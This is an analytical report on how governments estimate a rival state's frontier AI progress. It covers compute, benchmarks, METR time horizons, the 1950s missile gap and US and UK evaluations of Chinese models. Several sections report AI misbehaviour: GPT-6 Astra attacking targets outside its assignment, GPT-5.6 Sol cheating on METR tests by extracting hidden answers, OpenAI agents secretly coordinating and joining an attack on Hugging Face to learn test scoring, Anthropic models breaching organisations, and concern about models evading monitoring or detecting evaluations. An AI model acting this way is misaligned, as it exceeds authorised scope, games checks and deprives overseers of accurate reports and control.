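# Using AI to estimate a rival state's progress in frontier AI

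## What a state wants to know about a rival's AI, and what it can observe

Governments that regard artificial intelligence as a source of military and economic power want to know how capable a rival's best systems are, how fast they are improving and what their developers have not disclosed. Intelligence agencies, government testing institutes, think tanks and private research groups try to estimate this from the outside, many of them using only public data. Most of the published estimates are American or British and concern China, though Chinese officials face the same problem when assessing American developers.

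The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that write text and computer code and can carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. To train a model, developers use software to adjust its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts a very large body of text well. They then train it further for particular uses. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. During both training and inference, the model processes text as tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of one.

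Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips housed in data centres. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), by dividing each chip's processing speed by that of the American company Nvidia's H100 chip. Ten thousand chips that each run at half the H100's speed equal 5,000 H100e.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone, including a testing institute in a hostile country, can download, modify and run these open-weight models. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

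### The five quantities

"Who is ahead?" is really several questions, and a state can answer one of them correctly while getting another badly wrong.

The capability of a rival's released models is the easiest thing for a state to measure, because outsiders can give the models tasks and score the answers. The state can then compare the scores with those of its own models to find the capability lag, the time between one side releasing a model and the other releasing an equally capable one.

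The capability of unreleased models is harder to observe. A developer usually has a finished model for some time before releasing it, and may use it inside the company (internal deployment) or never release it. Tests of released models therefore give only a lower limit on a rival's capability.

The stock of compute is the number of H100e that a rival's developers can use. It includes chips they rent in other countries but not chips in warehouses.

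Algorithmic know-how consists of the better training methods, data and model designs that let a developer get more capability from the same chips. Analysts call the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute its algorithmic efficiency. In the simplest picture, efficiency and compute multiply, so a country with a quarter of its rival's compute and four times its efficiency can train an equally good model. A chip count alone therefore does not show who is ahead.

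Finally, a state also wants to know how fast its rival is improving. Errors in this estimate compound quickly. Suppose an analyst knows exactly how much compute a rival has today but believes it doubles every year, when it actually doubles every six months. After two years, the rival will have sixteen times its original compute, while the analyst will have predicted four times.

### Which sources reach which quantity

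Public material includes scientific papers, company announcements, speeches, job advertisements, government tenders and published AI models, which anyone can examine. Trade and company data cover customs records, annual accounts, prices and chip makers' sales. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Work that uses only publicly or commercially available material is called open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software. Secret collection adds signals intelligence (intercepted communications and electronic emissions) and human sources (people inside an organisation who pass on what they know).

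The grades in the table are judgements about what each kind of source records, not measurements. "Good" means the source can support a figure or a direct test, "partial" means it gives clues or sets limits, and "with access" means it could answer the question, but only if an agency has penetrated the right organisation.

| Quantity | Public documents | Trade and company data | Satellite images | Intercepts | Human sources |
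| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released models | good | partial | none | rarely needed | rarely needed |
| Unreleased models | partial | partial | none | with access | with access |
| Stock of compute | partial | good | partial | with access | with access |
| Algorithmic know-how | partial | none | none | with access | with access |
| Rate of improvement | partial | partial | partial | with access | with access |

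Satellites reveal less about AI than about tanks or missile silos. An analyst can use a data centre's size and heat to estimate how much electricity it draws, but satellite images don't show which chips it holds or what they are computing. A model is a set of files, so satellites can't see it. Open sources give mostly hints about unreleased models and know-how, and a rival can limit those hints by publishing less or later. It can also obscure how many chips it has by buying them through third countries.

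### The missile gap

The United States once spent several years estimating a closed rival's progress in a new technology from thin evidence, and the documents are now public. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to American territory. The first Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. For the next four years many American officials and politicians believed the Soviet Union was building ICBMs faster than the United States, and the supposed difference became known as the "missile gap".

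*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the forecasts of the time with the number of launchers that later analysis established. The forecasts come from a National Intelligence Estimate, which the American intelligence agencies approved as their agreed judgement in February 1960. The Air Force disagreed and entered its own figures.

| Date | Launchers actually deployed | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
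| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high, mostly because they overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would add them. The agencies and the Air Force agreed that it had about ten missiles ready in January 1960, which was nearly right. They then forecast that it would add well over a hundred launchers in the next eighteen months, but it added hardly any.

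Soviet engineers kept test-firing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and American analysts assumed that steady testing meant Moscow planned to deploy it widely. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact that June. But the SS-6 was a poor weapon. Its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long and each site needed an enormous amount of support equipment, so the Soviet leadership deployed only a handful and waited for a smaller successor.

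Some analysts noticed that the expected evidence was missing. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's guided missiles branch, asked American contractors what it took to field missiles and worked out that a force of 500 would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Nobody could see activity on that scale. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence, and nobody could refute that while large parts of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. Joan and John Bird, in the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describe the task as proving a negative, which required coverage of every potential launch site.

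Where evidence was missing, interests shaped the estimates. By August 1960 the Air Force was forecasting 700 Soviet missiles for mid-1963, while the director of the CIA preferred 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Birds point out that the service with the most to gain from a large threat exaggerated the most.

New kinds of evidence corrected the error. In August 1960 the first fully successful CORONA reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights, and by the following summer satellite photographs showed that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. Data from the test range showed that the Soviets were testing a new missile, which undermined the assumption that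 they would mass-produce the SS-6.

In September 1961 the agencies' new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put current strength at 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, a range that contains the eventual 91. The agencies reckoned that they had good coverage of just over half of the territory where missiles were likely to be, so the top of their range for current strength allowed for a few sites they had not found. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. The later figure for 1961 was four, so the satellites had brought the agencies to the right order of magnitude, but their estimate was still too high.

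In February 1960 Inlow told the CIA's director that only ten to twelve full-time analysts were working on missile deployment, and that doubling or tripling the analytical effort probably would not speed progress much over the next year or two. AI tools that read, translate and sort documents act much like extra analysts, so if Inlow's reasoning carries over, they help little with a quantity on which there is nothing to read. But he also conceded that his colleagues lacked the staff to go systematically through the material they already held. AI developers publish far more than Soviet rocket designers did, so for several of the five quantities, a shortage of analysts may matter more than a shortage of material.

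### Errors in both directions

An overestimate can feed an arms race. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, though it was itself ahead in missiles by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. It is debatable how much the estimators were to blame. *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968), a CIA talking paper, maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it, and blames the shock of the Soviet launches and public comparisons of estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. The agency was partly defending itself, but its criticism of the comparisons is a fair warning about method, because they set a guess about one side's future against the other side's official schedule. The uncertainty also did harm in another way. The search for launch sites led to the U-2 flight that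 Soviet forces shot down in May 1960, which ended the flights that were supplying the best photographs.

A government that believes a rival is close behind or ahead in AI may press its own developers to cut safety tests short, or spend heavily to close a gap that does not exist.

A state that underestimates a rival's progress may be caught by surprise. If it believes the rival is two years behind, it may leave its networks open to attacks it thinks the rival's models cannot yet carry out, or protect its own research less carefully because nobody seems close enough to exploit it. Some deterrence schemes also assume that each side can see roughly what the other is building. Biasing the estimate in either direction is unsafe, and an agency that always reports the worst case will repeat the Air Force's mistake.

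### What the American government says it knows

U.S. intelligence agencies say little in public about China's AI progress. In its *Annual Threat Assessment*, which draws on information up to 14 March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and judges that it aims to displace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030. The agencies write that China is spreading the use of AI at home and abroad with the help of a large pool of talent, extensive datasets, government money and foreign partnerships. They also write that advanced chips let developers train the largest models at speeds and scales that might otherwise be impossible, and report that China is accelerating its efforts to depend less on the United States for chips and AI.

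The section on AI gives judgements about rank and intention, but no figure for any of the five quantities. The 2025 assessment used similar wording. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted it as finding that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies may hold figures in secret, and in the foreword to the 2026 assessment they offer policymakers more information in a classified setting.

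The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends that the intelligence agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with possible consequences for national security. They are to work with the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Department of Commerce body that tests AI models. The word "projects" is broad enough to include models that a rival has not released. The recommendation sets no deadline and does not specify what the agencies should measure. It appears at the end of a list about getting Americans to adopt AI.

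Other items relate more directly to particular quantities. The White House wants CAISI to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition, which covers released models. It wants the Department of Commerce to work with intelligence officials to find the countries through which controlled chips leak, which relates to compute. It also wants the Department of Defense to regularly compare how far American and rival national security establishments have adopted AI tools. Adoption is separate from the five quantities, since an army can use a mediocre model well or ignore an excellent one. None of these items covers algorithmic know-how or the pace of improvement.

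The White House also reasons in the plan that, because the United States currently leads, the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. On that view, analysts trying to foresee a rival's capabilities should look first at American laboratories.

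## Measuring one's own laboratories first

Looking first at American laboratories helps only if American officials know what those laboratories have built. Estimating the capability lag requires the same knowledge, because an error in dating the matching American model changes the estimate by the same amount. Suppose a rival releases a model today, and analysts report a lag of six months because it matches an American model from six months ago. If their tests scored older American models too low, the true match might be a model from twelve months ago. The lag would then be twelve months, even though the analysts had measured the rival's model correctly.

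Some errors cancel when both sides' models take the same test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, notes that models' results are correlated, so a comparison between two models is slightly more precise than either model's score. Errors that affect only one side do not cancel. If a home laboratory has used a better model internally for four months, its lead is up to four months longer than release dates suggest, unless the rival is also holding back a better model.

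Domestic laboratories also give analysts a rare chance to check their methods. Analysts can estimate a laboratory's progress from outside, as they would a rival's, and then ask the laboratory for inside access to check the estimate.

### Tests before release

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff test models before their release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether a model could have answered a question about weapons. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI lists a clear government understanding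 of "the state of international AI competition" among the aims, so it intends the results partly for comparisons with rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* puts the number of participating laboratories at five. Meta was not one of them. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had examined Meta's most capable internal models that spring, along with those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participation is voluntary, and the centre has no permanent basis in law.

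Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story from November, describes a centre with $10 million a year, no permanent director and no recent publications. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The missile gap is a reason to take the critics seriously, since a politically adjusted estimate of one's own progress distorts the lag just as an inflated estimate of the rival's does.

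Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the American centre's budget, by the same account. Like the American centre, it tests models before release and relies on developers' cooperation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that block dangerous hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated network, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by compromising software they depended on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Testers with only the public version, which refuses advanced hacking requests, would have struggled to find this out.

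Government testers also need questions that were not in the models' training data. Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test with the American centre but keeps the data private. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company's Max Fenkell says this is because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

These arrangements cover released models well, but of the other four quantities they cover only unreleased models, and only when a developer submits them. CAISI's announcement mentions no access to training records, compute accounts or how staff use internal models, so the government's testers learn little about its own companies' algorithmic know-how or rate of improvement. METR (2026) met the same limit in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. It worried that future models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and concluded that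 no test before deployment could settle whether they would, because the answer "requires deep access to internal systems".

### New duties and promises

Most of the measures governments and companies added in 2026 are voluntary. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge how demanding it is, because the White House had still not released the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

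On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could in principle see far more than a government tester does, but a company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

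Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to go further. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the laboratory. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying the project began well before the promise and is separate from it.

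The binding duties on American developers come from the European Union and New York State. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and to evaluate the models itself. The Commission can therefore compel American developers to answer questions that CAISI can only ask. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Officials will learn from these reports what has gone wrong, but the reports won't include a measurement of how capable the models are.

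### The task-length measure and its ceiling

Even with full access, testers have to turn a model's behaviour into a number, and the best-known number has become unreliable for the strongest models. It is METR's time horizon, which the organisation's staff explain in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They pay skilled professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *p* is the model's chance of completing it, METR in effect fits this curve:

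*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The number *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It describes how hard a task the model can manage, and the model often finishes several times faster than a person. Even for tasks near the horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

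To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and it has few of those left for the best models. Of the suite's 228 tasks, METR says 31 take a person eight hours or longer, and only 5 take sixteen hours or longer. When a model solves almost all the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on a few long ones and on the analysts' choices. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in one statistical setting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. In May it added a warning that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

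METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June exposed another weakness. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR decided to treat those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
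| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of these figures puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. The highest is about 24 times larger. If horizons double every three and a half to four months, a factor of 24 represents well over a year of progress, so an analyst could shift the estimated lag by that much by changing a scoring rule. METR called none of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluator relied in part on the developer's own measurements. OpenAI also had a legal right to review the post.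 METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias: if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time would be wrong too. A state can therefore have more confidence in its estimate of how fast its own laboratories are progressing than in its estimate of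 their current level.

A test's ceiling is a bigger problem for comparisons, because two models that both exceed it look equal even if one is much better. A saturated test therefore makes the lag look shorter than it is. Test results are also weak evidence about skills outside the test's domain. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

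On 20 November METR published a revised measurement with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in the technology publication The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds "and are getting harder to measure", and the new tasks show one reason. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Developers train models most easily on work that a computer can check, and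 most benchmarks test the same kind of work, so their scores probably overstate a laboratory's general ability.

Models may also have begun to recognise when they are being tested. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's admission that its latest Astra model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the previous one. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, it could score too low or look too safe, and testers might not notice.

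### How much of the research AI already does

A state also needs to know how fast its own laboratories are progressing, and AI may be changing that pace by doing part of the research. The laboratories publish figures on this, but most are self-assessments.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models made the ratings. The figure may still be right, but outsiders cannot tell how much a different rater would change it.

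OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, performs well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November figures are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents, models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The "intern" works under direction and these agents worked alone, so the two claims can both be true, but an agent that fails most half-day tasks on its own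 is some way from being an independent researcher.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that models do far worse on messy real tasks than benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is widening. He has a point about the level of performance, since a model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks should manage most messy half-day tasks if the two kinds were equally hard. His account omits most of Anthropic's progress because he lacked comparable data from the company.

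The most thorough independent check was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and is reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

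METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding every other developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

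Staff opinion was a much poorer guide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed does not translate into the whole company's. In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic for basing a risk argument on a staff survey that METR found gave little evidence about the overall risk.

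| Claim | Figure | Who rated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude "leads" Anthropic's AI research | 26% of the work, August | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Staff productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times normal, October | Anthropic employees, in polls |
| Rate of improvement of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's scores |
| OpenAI has an "automated research intern" | reached by September | OpenAI |
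| Agents complete two-to-four-hour research tasks alone | 46%, October | OpenAI |

These figures let an analyst test how well progress can be judged from outside a laboratory. Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that the company has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The commentator Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably think the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. A foreign analyst watching Anthropic has only those public models, and an American analyst watching a Chinese developer is in the same position, so both should expect their estimates of the pace to lag behind actual progress.

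Anthropic's public statements showed a similar lag. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just under two and the company thought the real figure could plausibly be higher. One indicator in that version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

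Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He is probably right on the second point, since foreign laboratories would read an unredacted report as closely as domestic ones. A government could avoid this problem by reading the evidence in a classified setting, as it already can with CAISI's tests.

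### Incidents the laboratories found out about late

Security incidents in 2026 showed that laboratories do not always know what their own systems are doing. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

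OpenAI thus took a week to trace an attack by its own models, even though it had the logs. Anthropic took longer, disclosing at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, adds a similar disclosure about a Meta system and argues that the capacity to check AI systems is growing more slowly than the systems' abilities.

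Governments find out even later, because they usually hear from the company or the victim. In September a foreign company disclosed to Australian officials that an AI agent had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The officials had no testing arrangement of their own that would have caught it. A state in that position learns what a rival's or an ally's agents can do only after they have done it, and only if somebody reports it.

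## Testing the models a rival has released

A state can have its own staff test a rival's released models to learn what they can do, without waiting for an incident. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. Such tests are usually meant to estimate a capability lag in months. The estimate depends on a series of choices that together can change it by half a year.

### From test scores to months

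Testers can run an open-weight model on machines they control, where the developer can't watch them or swap the model for another. CAISI (2026) did this in April with DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using rented Nvidia chips and the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup, because a badly configured copy would have made the model look weaker than it is.

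The next step is to run benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that software can mark. Developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, so the nine that CAISI ran on V4 included two it considered uncontaminated. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

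Both sides' models have to work under the same conditions. A model that is allowed to use ten times as many tokens, or has better software for editing files, will solve more tasks. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and, within each test, the same token limit.

The nine percentages now have to become one number. CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. From one grid of right and wrong answers, it estimates both how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are models, and a model's chance *p* of solving a task is

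*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty and *e* is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), come to *e*^(*θ* − *δ*). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the stronger model's odds exceed the weaker one's by the same factor on every task. Software then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole grid.

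CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. It scored V4 at 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

To convert a gap in scores into months, the analyst looks for an earlier American model with the same ability. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before, so CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months.

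Two models rarely have exactly the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to handle this: match the rival's model to the American model that scored just above it, match it to the one just below, or draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. All three estimate how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Estimating how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level requires a forecast.

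The random error in such a score is small, and the choice of tests matters far more. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 460 points more than V4. If GPT-5 is at V4's level, American models were gaining about 54 points a month, and V4's margin of error of 28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for the same model. The table gives CAISI's results and each test's share of the total weight, calculated from CAISI's rule that the five fields count equally, as do the tests within each field.

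| Test | Field | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | abstract reasoning | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | software | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | software | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | science | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | science | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
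| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 is close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on the lower six tests, as DeepSeek claimed, but trails it by 14 to 17 percentage points on the top three. DeepSeek's report omitted those three, which carry half the weight in CAISI's suite. Weighting all nine tests equally would cut their share to a third and shorten the estimated lag. V4's score on one of the three, the hacking test, is also less certain, because CAISI ran only part of the test and estimated the rest with its statistical model.

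There is a good argument for giving heavy weight to tests that show a wide gap between strong and weak models. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, came within eight points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and within five on FrontierScience, but scored 32% on the hacking test against GPT-5.5's 71%. A benchmark on which a developer's small model scores nearly as well as its best one is a poor measure of the gap between two countries.

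The evaluation's weakness is that outsiders can't check parts of it. When CAISI published the evaluation, it had not yet released a detailed description of PortBench or a full account of its scoring method. Keeping a test private helps prevent developers from training on it, but also makes it harder for critics to find flaws.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's chart with the fairly steady gap in the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. There is some basis for the suspicion, since the statement accompanying CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

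CAISI's only published response to the charge that it cherry-picked tests is that it committed to the suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. That rules out adding a test because V4 failed it, but the suite as a whole could still favour the kinds of work that American developers have trained for. CAISI did publish V4's favourable results along with its unfavourable ones.

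People may disagree over whether the gap is widening or steady partly because they measure it in different units. CAISI also writes that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which is a steady lag. If the leader gains more points per month than it used to, a constant eight-month lag means a growing gap in points.

Scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, support CAISI's figure more than DeepSeek's. Epoch also fits one ability score per model, using dozens of benchmarks. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9, and GPT-5, released eight months earlier, scored 150. Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, appeared in the same month as V4 and scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025, so its lag is between 5 and 8.5 months. On these scores, a two-month lag looks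 too short for any Chinese model released that spring.

Cost comparisons also depend on which American models V4 is compared with. To judge V4's cost relative to its ability, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with its cost ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher across the seven. The filter greatly affects the price gap but doesn't affect the eight-month lag. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead compared V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, because the two were about equally good at hacking. On tasks that both solved reliably, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

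### Hacking tests and Kimi K3

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones. Both open models were Chinese and the closed ones were American, so the result also describes the gap between the countries. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and V4 matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025.

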